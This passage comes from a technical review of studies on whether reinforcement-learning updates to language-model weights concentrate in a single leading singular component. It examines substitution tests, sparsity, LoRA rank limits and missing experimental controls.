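The top 1 percent of components, about 41 in a matrix of this size, hold 9.6 percent of the energy under DAPO and 7.1 percent under SFT when the leading component is excluded. The leading component therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between the two methods in the energy held by the top 1 percent. These figures suggest that the spectra are fairly similar below the leading component.

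Cai and colleagues give three reasons why reinforcement learning should produce concentrated updates. The model trains on its own outputs, which favours small corrections to what it already does. Clipping and penalties for drift limit how far an update can spread. Finally, a small set of decisive tokens may account for most of the improvement. They cite on-policy distillation and direct preference optimization as support because each has one of the first two features. But distillation from a stronger model's texts has neither, and its update is more concentrated than theirs by both measures, although the comparison is imperfect because that run used a different, 7-billion-parameter model. Its leading component recovers almost none of the accuracy, while the leading component from on-policy distillation recovers more than half despite having a smaller share of the norm. A component's share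 of the norm therefore seems to be a poor guide to what it does.

The average update norms differ even more than the shares, by a factor of about a thousand between DAPO and SFT. The paper's main text gives the difference as "one to two orders of magnitude", which doesn't match the table. Part of the gap comes from the SFT run's higher learning rate, but the DAPO figure is also surprisingly low. At a learning rate of one millionth, one AdamW step can change a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a norm of up to about 0.004, so six steps in independent directions would already give a norm of 0.01. Rounding in the saved weights may have erased some of the change, or the average may include many small matrices. The norms are worth recomputing before anyone relies on the factor of a thousand.

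### Few changed weights, many directions

An update can also be simple in the sense of being sparse, meaning that most weights stay the same. Sparsity has little to do with rank. For example, a large identity matrix is almost entirely zeros, yet it has full rank and no leading direction. A matrix filled with ones has no zeros but has rank 1. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights but that the updates are nearly full-rank.

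*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on newer models. It counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by less than 0.1 percent, which in bfloat16 means the stored values are identical. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT. A DAPO run from Qwen3-8B-Base left 79.7 percent unchanged.

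The changed weights also tend to be the same ones from run to run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model using different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, for any two runs, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either run changed in both. The overlap would have been 37 to 47 percent if the runs had changed weights independently of each other. The changed weights form stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix.

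Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the sparsity to zero gradients. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues dispute this, because most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Many of the "unchanged" weights had apparently received updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

Rounding the weights in saved checkpoints can by itself add a long tail to the update's spectrum. Suppose the true update had rank 1 and rounding erased a random 80 percent of its entries. The leading component of what remained would hold only about 20 percent of the energy, and the rest would be spread over thousands of small components. Real rounding erases changes to large weights first, rather than at random, but it also spreads energy into small components. A nearly full rank is therefore weak evidence that training used many directions. Comparing the spectra of the 32-bit weights with those of the saved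 ones would show how much of the tail comes from rounding.

Stripes, by contrast, raise the leading share expected by chance. If all the change falls in a fifth of the rows and is otherwise random, the leading component holds 5.1 percent of the norm instead of 3.1. That is still far below 19.3 percent, but it shows that a plain random matrix is too lenient a baseline. A better one would be the real ΔW with the sign of each entry randomized. This keeps every magnitude, and therefore the stripes and zeros, so any excess in the real σ₁ over the randomized one must come from the pattern of signs.

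### Why one component stands out

Each token's gradient δxᵀ, the returning signal times the input, has rank 1, but a sum of them need not. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, worked out when the sum comes close to rank 1. In the notation used here, let v₁ be the leading input direction of the average gradient, and split each input into a part along v₁ and a remainder perpendicular to it, x = a v₁ + x⊥. With A for the token's advantage and E for the average over tokens,

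$$E[A\,\delta x^{\top}] = E[A\,a\,\delta]\,v_1^{\top} + R,\qquad R=E[A\,\delta x_{\perp}^{\top}].$$

The first term has rank 1 whatever the tokens are. As the number of tokens grows, the energy share of the leading component approaches

$$\frac{\lVert E[A\,a\,\delta]\rVert^2}{\lVert E[A\,a\,\delta]\rVert^2+\lVert R\rVert_F^2},$$

and it reaches 1 only if R is zero, which happens when the remainders cancel in the average.

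A direction that makes up little of each token's contribution can still produce a large spike in the summed update if it recurs across tokens, because the other parts partly cancel. Suppose that every token has the same advantage, that every δ and every x has length 1, and that each has a tenth of its energy along a direction shared by all tokens, with the rest independent from token to token. Then each δxᵀ has 1 percent of its energy in the shared rank-1 part. In a sum over N tokens, the shared part grows in proportion to N and the rest in proportion to √N, so the shared part holds N/(N + 99) of the energy. That is 50 percent for 100 tokens and 99 percent for 10,000.

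Decugis and colleagues tested this on the output head, the model's last matrix, which turns a token's final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 programming problems and varied the weight of correct and failed answers. GRPO balances the two, while their failure-weighted variant gives failed answers more weight, for example twice as much. They also analysed one GRPO run on a 14-billion-parameter model.

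| Model size | Stage | GRPO, leading share of energy in the output head | Failure-weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | After 500 steps | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| 7 billion | End of training | 62% | 78–96% |
| 14 billion | End of training | 11% | – |
| 32 billion | End of training | 2.2% | 45.6% |

Both GRPO and failure-weighted training began with an almost rank-1 weight change. The GRPO update then spread over more directions, while the failure-weighted update spread much less. Concentration falls steeply with model size, but the evidence comes from a single run at 14 billion parameters and a different model family at 32 billion. In the 14-billion run, the largest singular value was 4.5 times the second, yet 89 percent of the energy lay outside the leading component. The ratio of these two values can detect a spike, but it doesn't measure how much energy is in the tail.

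These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 3.7 percent from Cai and colleagues, which is an average over matrices. The output head accounted for less than a tenth of the whole update's norm in the GRPO runs at 7 billion parameters, and 0.7 percent at 32 billion. The algebra holds for any matrix in the model, but for the inner matrices, someone would still have to measure whether their inputs share a direction and whether the remainders cancel.

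To explain the effect of failures, Decugis and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions differ from one another more than correct ones do, so the remainders from failed answers cancel more completely. Their measurements of the final vectors fit this explanation. In an early checkpoint, the average cosine between remainders was 0.018 for tokens in correct answers and 0.005 for tokens in failed ones, and correct answers had the higher value in every checkpoint they list.

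Their second check points the other way, I think it is fair to say, although they count it as confirmation.

The batch held 8,968 tokens from correct answers and 54,700 from failed ones. If the two groups differed only in number of tokens, the average remainder term R would be about 0.40 times as large for failures as for successes, because more terms cancel more fully. If the terms for failures also cancelled better for some other reason, the ratio should be below 0.40. The measured ratio was between 0.73 and 0.79.

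It is also unclear how weighting failures more heavily would concentrate the update. When a model trains only on fresh samples of its own, adding the same constant to all the advantages for a problem leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Doubling the penalty for failures is equivalent to rescaling the advantages and subtracting a constant, so in expectation it only changes how much each problem counts. If failure weighting does concentrate the update, it probably does so through sampling noise, the reuse of slightly outdated samples or the optimizer, none of which appear in the formula for the expected gradient.

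In the runs that did not balance successes and failures, the leading output direction had a negative entry for over 99.9 percent of the vocabulary and was almost the same from run to run, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. Decugis and colleagues interpret this direction as a general suppression of text that isn't code, such as Chinese, Russian or Thai words. Suppressing such text helps on programming problems but is hardly a new way of reasoning.

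The extra concentration did not improve accuracy much either. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, a failure-weighted 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.4 percent at the first attempt, against 52.6 percent for GRPO. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 79.6 percent, against 80.6 percent for GRPO. The failure-weighted model's gains also depended on the last layers of the network. When Decugis and colleagues periodically reset the last four layers towards their starting weights, its accuracy fell back to its starting level, whereas the GRPO model benefited from the reset.

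### Leading directions of the update and of the original weights

The leading singular vectors of the starting matrix W₀ are the input directions it amplifies most and the output directions it maps them to. They may be entirely different from the leading singular vectors of ΔW, which show where the matrix changed most.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that training on the model's own samples keeps each step small, and that the structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update away from the leading directions of W₀. When they compared trained models with their starting points, they found that reinforcement learning hardly changed the singular values of the weights and rotated the leading singular vectors only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. But a small update can't rotate singular vectors far if their singular values are well separated, whatever the update's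 direction, so the contrast may reflect the size of the updates rather than their direction.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran a more specific test using what they call principal weights. To identify these, they kept only the top k components of W₀ and marked the largest-magnitude entries in the resulting matrix. The weights that changed during reinforcement learning overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance, and with weights close to zero more than expected by chance. However, rounding would produce the same result, because principal weights tend to be large. When they removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap dropped further, as it would if rounding were responsible.

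Their training experiments provide stronger evidence than the overlap counts. They restricted reinforcement learning to chosen subsets of the weights and tracked how far the model's output probabilities moved from the starting model's. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training the non-principal and the small weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed the unrestricted run and reached a similar accuracy. They also tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading components of W₀. It showed no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. So the leading directions of W₀ seem to be a poor place to train, even if the overlap counts don't prove that ordinary training avoids them.

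In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared the share of an update's energy that changes a matrix's singular values with the share expected by chance. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million independent directions of change, and to a first approximation only 4,096 of them alter its singular values. A random update would therefore put 1/4,096 of its energy into those directions. They divided the measured share by the share expected by chance, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average ratios for the different types of matrix were between 1.02 and 1.35 after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and between 89 and 1,364 for the SFT stage that preceded it.

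Reinforcement learning shows no special tendency to preserve the singular values, since a random update of the same size would have preserved them about as well. SFT is the unusual case, because a far larger share of its update's energy goes into changing them than in a random update.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues then tested whether the small changes in the singular values matter. When they restored the old singular values in the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model but kept its new singular vectors, most of the gain remained. The reverse swap, with new values and old vectors, did not give comparable gains. The first result is not very surprising, because the changes in the singular values account for only about 3 percent of the norm of the update, or 0.09 percent of its energy, so the restored model keeps nearly all of the change that training made. The right control would be to remove a random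 part of the update of the same size.

Training with the singular values held fixed from the start is a stronger test. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this method matched AdamW's 400-step accuracy in 260 steps and finished 2.2 points higher. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, allowing the singular values to change as well made almost no difference, with 29.6 percent accuracy against 29.4. Training only the singular values gave limited improvement, though that leaves very few parameters to train.

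None of this conflicts with a spike in ΔW. To a first approximation, an update changes the k-th singular value of W₀ by

$$u_k^{\top}\,\Delta W\,v_k ,$$

where uₖ and vₖ are the singular vectors of W₀. If ΔW consists of a single component σuvᵀ, this becomes σ(uₖ·u)(v·vₖ), which is tiny unless u and v line up with the same pair of old vectors. For example, let

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

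The update has rank 1, so its leading component holds all of its energy. It connects the second input direction of W₀ to the first output direction, which turns the singular vectors slightly but only moves the singular values from 10 and 5 to 10.0007 and 4.9997. Even an update that is as concentrated as possible can therefore leave the singular values of the weights almost unchanged.

Stable singular values don't show where the leading component of ΔW lies relative to the top singular directions of W₀. A direct test would measure how much of the component's output direction, u₁, lies within the space spanned by the top output directions of W₀, and do the same for v₁ and the input directions. With 4,096 dimensions and the top 41 directions, the projection of a random unit vector onto that space would have a length of about 0.10. A clearly smaller value would mean that the leading component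 overlaps less with the strongest directions of W₀ than a random direction would.

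## Testing whether the leading component carries the accuracy gain

The leading component of Cai and colleagues' DAPO update holds only about 4 percent of the update's energy, so its size gives little reason to think it matters. Finding out what it does requires adding this component alone to the base model and testing the resulting model on problems.

### The substitution test

The test has four steps:

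1. For every weight matrix, compute ΔW and keep only its leading component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
2. Multiply it by the rescaling factor α.
3. Add the result to the starting matrix W₀.
4. Run the altered model on benchmarks and compare its accuracy with that of the fully trained model.

Cai and colleagues tested the altered models on six benchmarks. Four contain mathematics problems (the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K), and the other two, Minerva and GPQA, contain harder quantitative and scientific questions. On average, the altered models reached 99.17 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy. They sometimes did better than the fully trained models when the training method was DAPO, GRPO or RLOO (a close relative of GRPO).

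An average of ratios can hide failures, because a model at 105 percent offsets one at 93 percent. The bar chart on the paper's first page is also easy to misread, because it shows models that keep the top 1 percent of components, which is dozens per matrix. The results for a single component are in a separate figure.

The paper's tables give absolute scores for single-component models in only one run, in which Qwen3-4B-Base learned Kuhn poker, a three-card game, by playing against itself. At the end of training, the full model won 65 percent of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and the single-component model won 62 percent. Both scored 77 percent on MATH-500, up from 45 percent for the full model after the first 5 percent of training. Playing poker doesn't teach mathematics, so the MATH-500 gain probably comes from something more general, such as finishing the working and stating an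 answer in the expected form.

### Relative accuracy and gain recovered

Let a₀ be the accuracy of the starting model, a that of the altered model and a_T that of the fully trained model. Cai and colleagues' figure of 99.17 percent is a relative accuracy, a/a_T. The gain recovered is a different quantity:

$$\text{gain recovered}=\frac{a-a_0}{a_T-a_0}=\frac{R-b}{1-b},\qquad R=\frac{a}{a_T},\quad b=\frac{a_0}{a_T}.$$

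Suppose the starting model solves 48.2 percent of the problems and the trained model 71.5 percent. The starting model's relative accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the trained model's, is already 67 percent, even though it has recovered none of the gain. An altered model with a relative accuracy of 90 percent has recovered 69 percent of the gain, and one with 99.17 percent has recovered 97.5 percent. The two measures therefore differ more as the altered model's accuracy falls further below the trained model's.

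Cai and colleagues' tables contain no scores for the starting models, so the nearest substitute is the checkpoint after 5 percent of training. For the DAPO run from Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over the six benchmarks rises from 35.45 at that checkpoint to 53.38 at the end. For the run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much stronger model, it rises from 60.69 to 73.65. If the altered models had the average relative accuracy of 99.17 percent, they would have recovered 97.5 and 95.3 percent of these gains, respectively. The starting models were presumably weaker than the checkpoints, which would bring both figures closer to 99. The main result for fully trained models therefore still holds when accuracy is measured as a share of the gain.

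Both measures can be computed for the poker run, again with the 5 percent checkpoint as the start, and for one model that Ye and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B-R1. It apparently started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose scores they also list.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Trained | Leading components only | Relative accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker run, games won, end of training | 3 | 65 | 62 | 95.4% | 95.2% |
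| Poker run, MATH-500, end of training | 45 | 77 | 77 | 100% | 100% |
| Poker run, MATH-500, 80% of training | 45 | 73 | 71 | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Poker run, MATH-500, 10% of training | 45 | 52 | 51 | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 93.7% | 57.6% |

The scores from the poker run are rounded to whole percentages, so at 10 percent of training, the share of the gain recovered could be anywhere between 71 and 100 percent from rounding alone.

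Early in training, the trained model has hardly improved, so any altered model that stays close to the starting model will have a high relative accuracy. If the starting model solves 48.2 percent of problems and the checkpoint solves 52 percent, the starting model already has a relative accuracy of 93 percent. A relative accuracy of 95 percent would then mean that the leading component recovered less than a third of the gain. Cai and colleagues report that the component does slightly worse than the full update early in training and catches up later, and they suggest that this is because the gradients have not yet settled into a stable direction. But a slight shortfall in relative accuracy at an early checkpoint can mean that most of the gain is missing. The claim that the leading component dominates throughout training is therefore much less secure than the claim that it dominates at the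 end.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues also ran the test on models trained by other methods and varied the number of components they kept. The values below are for MATH-500 and must be relative accuracies, since the DAPO model itself solves only 81 percent of these problems.

| Components kept | DAPO | Direct preference optimization | On-policy distillation | SFT | Distillation from a stronger model's texts |
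|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62.3% | 56.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Top 1% | 100% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Top 10% | 100% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Top 50% | 100% | 88.3% | 80.3% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| Top 90% | 100% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |

In the full table, all eight values for DAPO are exactly 100.00 percent. Sampled answers are unlikely to give exactly that value eight times, so Cai and colleagues probably capped or rounded the values.

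Without the untouched model's score, the middle columns don't show how much of the gain the leading component recovered, and it may have recovered none. A starting model's relative accuracy can't be lower than its plain accuracy, because the trained model solves at most 100 percent of the problems. After a tenth of the RLOO run, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 57.25 percent of MATH-500. If the untouched model does about as well, its relative accuracy is at least about 57 percent in every column that starts from it. The 56.4 percent for on-policy distillation would then mean that the leading component recovered nothing, though the untouched model may well be weaker than that.

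The SFT result is odder. A relative accuracy of 2.5 percent means that the altered model solved at most 2.5 percent of the problems, or about 12 out of 500. Qwen3-8B-Base probably solves far more without further training. If so, the leading component of the SFT update made the model much worse.

The rescaling is the most likely explanation. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have a typical size of 0.02 has a norm of about 82, and if the entries were random, its largest singular value would be about 2.6. The average SFT update has a norm of 10.75, and the rescaling puts all of it into one direction. The result is about four times as strong as the strongest direction in the random matrix, although pretrained matrices tend to have a few larger singular values than random ones. The corresponding norm in the DAPO model is 0.01, according to the published figures. The test therefore changed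 the SFT model drastically and the DAPO model hardly at all.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Keeping the top 90 percent of the components leaves out only the smallest tenth, which hold at most 10 percent of the energy. In a random matrix of the shapes used here, they would hold between 0.1 and about 4 percent. The altered matrices are therefore close to the SFT model's, and α is close to 1, yet the model has lost more than half its accuracy. Perhaps the altered models kept the starting model's embeddings or normalization weights, or their answers were no longer in the form that the grading program accepts.

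Two more experiments would settle whether the size of the rescaled component caused the SFT model's accuracy to collapse. The first multiplies that component by a factor λ and raises λ slowly from 0, where the altered model is the same as the starting model. Because α is 13, the component has its natural size at λ = 0.08. If accuracy rises above the starting level before it collapses, the leading component of SFT carries part of the gain, and the contrast with reinforcement learning is partly an artefact of scale. The second experiment adds a random rank-1 matrix with the same norm of 10.75. If that also reduces accuracy to almost nothing, the collapse is not evidence about SFT. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would also help.

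### The effect of enlargement, and of other components

Cai and colleagues varied λ for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose quickly with λ, peaked at about 0.7 and then levelled off. They conclude that the component's effect depends mainly on its magnitude. If this run had the DAPO run's average α of 5.2, the peak is at 3.6 times the component's natural size, and the natural size is at λ = 0.19, where accuracy is still rising. Ye and colleagues write that without rescaling the component would be too small to take effect, but they give no score for that case. On this evidence, an enlarged copy of the component seems sufficient for the accuracy gain, but the component at its natural size in the trained model probably is not.

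Some lower-ranked components also raised accuracy, though those with smaller singular values helped less. Since the components are perpendicular to each other, these additional gains need an explanation. Cai and colleagues propose that the components all express one "unified reasoning-enhancement pattern".

A simpler explanation is that a useful change can span several components of the decomposition. Suppose the useful change in a matrix has a cosine of 0.98 with the leading component and 0.19 with the second. In the trained model, the leading component holds 19.3 percent of the update's norm, so it moves the weights along the useful change by 0.98 × 0.193 = 0.19 of that norm. Rescaling the second component to the full norm moves them equally far, by 1 × 0.19. A lower component can therefore help after rescaling even if its overlap with the useful change is fairly small.

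Such mixing is likely when singular values are nearly equal. In the update of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, Ye and colleagues list 20 of 196 weight matrices whose second singular value is at most 70 percent of the first. The two values are closer in most of the matrices, so which component comes first may be partly accidental.

The starting model may instead be close to a threshold, for example between rambling and stating a final answer, so that many different weight changes of the right size would push it across. Comparing the leading component with lower ones can't rule this out, because the lower ones also come from training. Ruling it out requires a comparison with a direction that is independent of training.

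### What the altered models lose

Reinforcement learning changes more than accuracy in mathematics. Ye and colleagues applied the substitution once to each of five trained models, then tested instruction following (IF-Eval), knowledge (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions). The table shows the altered model's score minus the trained model's score, in percentage points.

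| Trained model | IF-Eval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | −7.2 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | −6.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | −3.2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +20.9 |

The scores have error margins of 0.7 to 2.2 points, so a single loss of 3 points is weak evidence of a real decline. But 15 of the 16 differences for the four Qwen-based models are negative, which chance is unlikely to explain. The table has no mathematics benchmark, so it doesn't show whether these models kept their gains.

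From these losses, Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded components preserve the model's other abilities, though in their conclusion they credit the leading component instead, evidently by a slip. Their figures for the Qwen2.5-7B family don't fit that inference very well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contains no part of the update, yet it scores 78.7 on IF-Eval, 74.6 on MMLU and 78.3 on SafetyBench, while the altered model scores 74.6, 71.2 and 73.2. If the discarded components preserved these abilities, the Instruct model should lack them too. The enlarged leading component must be causing the damage. Either the rest of the update repairs this damage in the trained model, or the damage never arises there because the component is several times smaller. Adding the component at its natural size would show which explanation is right.

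Only the Llama model's update also includes two rounds of SFT. If those rounds lowered its knowledge and safety scores, the altered model would look better simply because it leaves out most of their effect. Adding a row for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the published table would show how much of the 20.9-point gain is a return to the score before SFT. Even in this model, instruction following got slightly worse.

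### Periodic Rank-1 Substitution

Ye and colleagues also moved the substitution inside the training run. Their procedure, Periodic Rank-1 Substitution, works as follows:

1. Train all the weights with GRPO for 10 steps.
2. Subtract the starting weights from the current ones and decompose the difference for each matrix.
3. Replace the current weights with the starting weights plus the leading components.
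4. Train for another 10 steps from there, and repeat.

Because step 2 always subtracts the original starting weights, the accumulated update has rank 1 in every matrix after each reset. It can gain other components only during the next 10 steps.

They compared training with resets to ordinary GRPO in two settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and held out 1,000 puzzles for testing. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. In both settings, ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher rewards during training, but its test accuracy was only marginally better. Safety scores fell noticeably in the runs with resets.

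Ye and colleagues call this "implicit reward overfitting". They think the other components raise the reward on the training problems without helping on new ones, and that removing them makes the model rely on the core of the reasoning skill.

Several simpler explanations would produce the same curves. Every reset discards most of the update's energy, so the model starts each cycle weaker. The training curve includes the weak steps right after a reset, while a test at the end of a cycle would measure the model after it has recovered. By then the model has also had up to 10 steps of unrestricted training, so it is no longer a rank-1 model. The definition of the component includes rescaling, but the description of the procedure doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the resets rescale the component. Without rescaling, each reset would also shrink the update considerably. The optimizer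 further disturbs training if it keeps its running averages from before the reset, because they were computed for weights that have since been replaced.

Overfitting is also a doubtful explanation. If a run goes through its data only once, the model earns each reward on a problem it has never trained on, so the training reward already measures performance on new problems. The two curves could then differ because of how the answers are chosen. The training reward averages eight sampled answers per problem. Ordinary GRPO may concentrate probability on the answer the model already favoured, which raises this average but changes the test score little if the test uses the model's most likely answer.

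Showing overfitting would require scoring both models on training and held-out problems with the same sampling settings and scoring rule. If ordinary GRPO scored higher only on the training problems, Ye and colleagues would be right. Showing that the leading component in particular is responsible would require a third run that resets to a different component of the same size.

### Training under a rank limit

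LoRA is another way to test sufficiency. It doesn't need α, because the size of the low-rank update is learned during training. If a rank-1 run matches full training, one component per matrix is enough for the gain.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, makes the best-known claim of this kind. According to *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026), Schulman's paper found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Schulman's paper explains this by arguing that rewards carry so little information that a small adapter can absorb it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists other successes, including a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reasoning improved substantially after about nine dollars of training.

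The most detailed comparison is by Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepMath-Hard, a set of 5,399 of the hardest problems from a mathematics collection. They changed only the adapter's rank and measured accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 77.3 |

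Training at rank 1 did at least as well as full training while changing 2.7 million parameters instead of 8 billion, but its two-point lead is meaningless because it comes from one random seed. Over three seeds, full training averaged 73.2 percent with a spread of 7.6 points.

The collapse at rank 128 is not evidence for or against low-rank updates. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so it failed because of a problem in training, not a lack of capacity. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported no such collapse at the same rank with the same starting model. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the boundary.

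The comparison does not give the untrained model's score, but the larger-batch runs suggest that it is near zero. At a batch size of 256, the adapters of rank 64 and above scored near zero throughout training. If the untrained model also scores near zero under the same grading, relative accuracy is nearly equal to the fraction of the gain recovered, and rank 1 recovered all of the gain. But Qwen3-8B can surely solve some of these problems before training, so a score near zero would mean that it mostly fails to put its answer in the box where the grading program looks. Much of the rise to 79 percent may then come from learning to put the answer there, and it would not be surprising if one direction per matrix were enough for that.

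The low-rank adapter did worse outside mathematics. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, an adapter of rank 8 solved 11.8 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for full training. QuanTA, another small adapter, but one that can spread its update over many directions, solved 20.6 percent. These results again come from a single seed, and Kazakov and Javat didn't run rank 1 here. Still, the gap is large relative to the scores, so the result from mathematics may not extend to reasoning in general.

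Relative accuracy can also mislead when it is used to claim that adapters match full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on its own reflections about failed attempts, adapters of rank 128 reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3 percent, so the difference is 1.6 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. The share of the gain that the adapters recovered depends on the starting score. It would be 95 percent if the model started at 40 percent, and 81 percent if it started at 65 percent.

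A rank limit may also help for reasons that have nothing to do with where the gain lies. Rottman and colleagues trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters in short GRPO runs and found that LoRA kept its accuracy without the usual penalty for drift. The higher the rank, the further the model's output probabilities moved from those of the starting model. They also derive an upper bound on this drift for a simplified network with one layer, in which the rank r enters through the factor

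$$\left(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k\right)^2 ,$$

where d and k are the numbers of outputs and inputs. With 4,096 of each, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increases the factor by only 23 percent, though the bound also contains its exponential. The measurements are more persuasive than the bound. If a rank limit acts as a brake, a rank-1 run could match full training partly because it avoids instability, and not only because the gain fits into one direction.

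*When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO, giving higher-rank adapters to layers with larger gradients. This scheme had helped in supervised fine-tuning, but under GRPO the model scored 4.5 points lower than when every layer had the same rank and the total number of parameters was equal. The result concerns layers, not components within a matrix, but it is another case in which the largest part of a reinforcement learning signal was not the most useful part to favour.

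### Sufficiency, necessity and the controls

All the experiments so far test whether the leading components of the weight updates are sufficient for the accuracy gain. Testing whether the trained model needs them requires subtracting each update's leading component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, from the corresponding trained matrix.

The success of the lower-ranked components suggests that removing the leading component might do little harm, at least if the others also work without being scaled up. But if the gain requires both the leading component and the rest of the update, removing the leading component would greatly reduce accuracy, even though adding it alone to the starting model achieves little.

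| Control | What it would show | Reported by Cai and colleagues or Ye and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting model, with the same prompts and grading | How much of the score training added | By Ye and colleagues for one model, on tasks other than mathematics |
| Leading component at its natural size | Whether the component that training produced is enough | No separate score; Cai and colleagues' curve for λ covers the range |
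| Lower-ranked component in its place | Whether the leading one is special | Yes, by Cai and colleagues; it helps less, but often substantially |
| Random direction, rescaled to the same norm | Whether any push of that size would do | No |
| Leading component from another run | Whether the direction belongs to the model, the data or the single run | No |
| Trained model without its leading component | Whether the component is necessary | No |
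| Trained model without another part of equal size | Whether any such removal does the same harm | No |

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses such controls in a neighbouring field. It adds vectors to a starting model's internal states as the model writes, without changing the weights, and measures the gain recovered, which is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes. The full method recovered about 77 percent for two models trained by reinforcement learning, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Vectors chosen at random but applied at the learned strengths gave −8 and −1 percent. Adding the right vectors at random positions in the text gave −8 percent for the smaller model but 28 percent for the larger one, so timing accounts for only part of the effect in the larger model.

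A random rank-1 matrix could fail as a control merely because its effect is too weak. If both of its vectors are random, a typical input is almost perpendicular to the random v, so the matrix barely changes the output. The real v₁ may point along a direction that many inputs share, and the real component would then change the output far more at the same norm. It would be fairer to keep v₁ and randomize only u₁, which preserves when the change occurs and how large it is but alters its direction. The opposite control, with the real u₁ and a random v, would need to be scaled until its average change to the output matched that of the real component.

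Substituting components from other runs would be just as informative. If the direction reflects something stable about the model and the task, two runs that differ only in their random seed should yield interchangeable components. A harder test would use the leading components from a run on the same problems with random rewards. If these components, rescaled in the same way, also raised accuracy on MATH-500, the gain would reflect a change that almost any reinforcement learning produces in the model, whether or not the rewards favour correct answers.

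## Relating the direction to accuracy, module by module

The substitution test changes every matrix in the model at once, so it can't show which of them produce the accuracy gain. For each weight matrix, or module, Cai and colleagues use a regression to measure how well the output direction u₁ tracks the model's accuracy during training. They take a good fit as a sign that the module contributes to better reasoning. The fits are very good, but the same procedure also fits random numbers very well. Experiments that put the update back into only some layers are better evidence of which layers produce the gain.

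### Fitting accuracy to u₁

The procedure for one module has five steps:

1. Collect u₁ and the model's accuracy at each of T checkpoints.
2. Stack the vectors as the rows of a table X, with one column for each of the d entries of u₁, and scale every column to zero mean and unit variance.
3. Give each column a weight proportional to its correlation with accuracy. If y is the list of accuracies minus their mean, the weights are w = Xᵀy, up to a constant factor.
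4. Compute the score z = Xw, which is one number per checkpoint.
5. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from z, and compute its R², the share of the variance in accuracy that the line accounts for.

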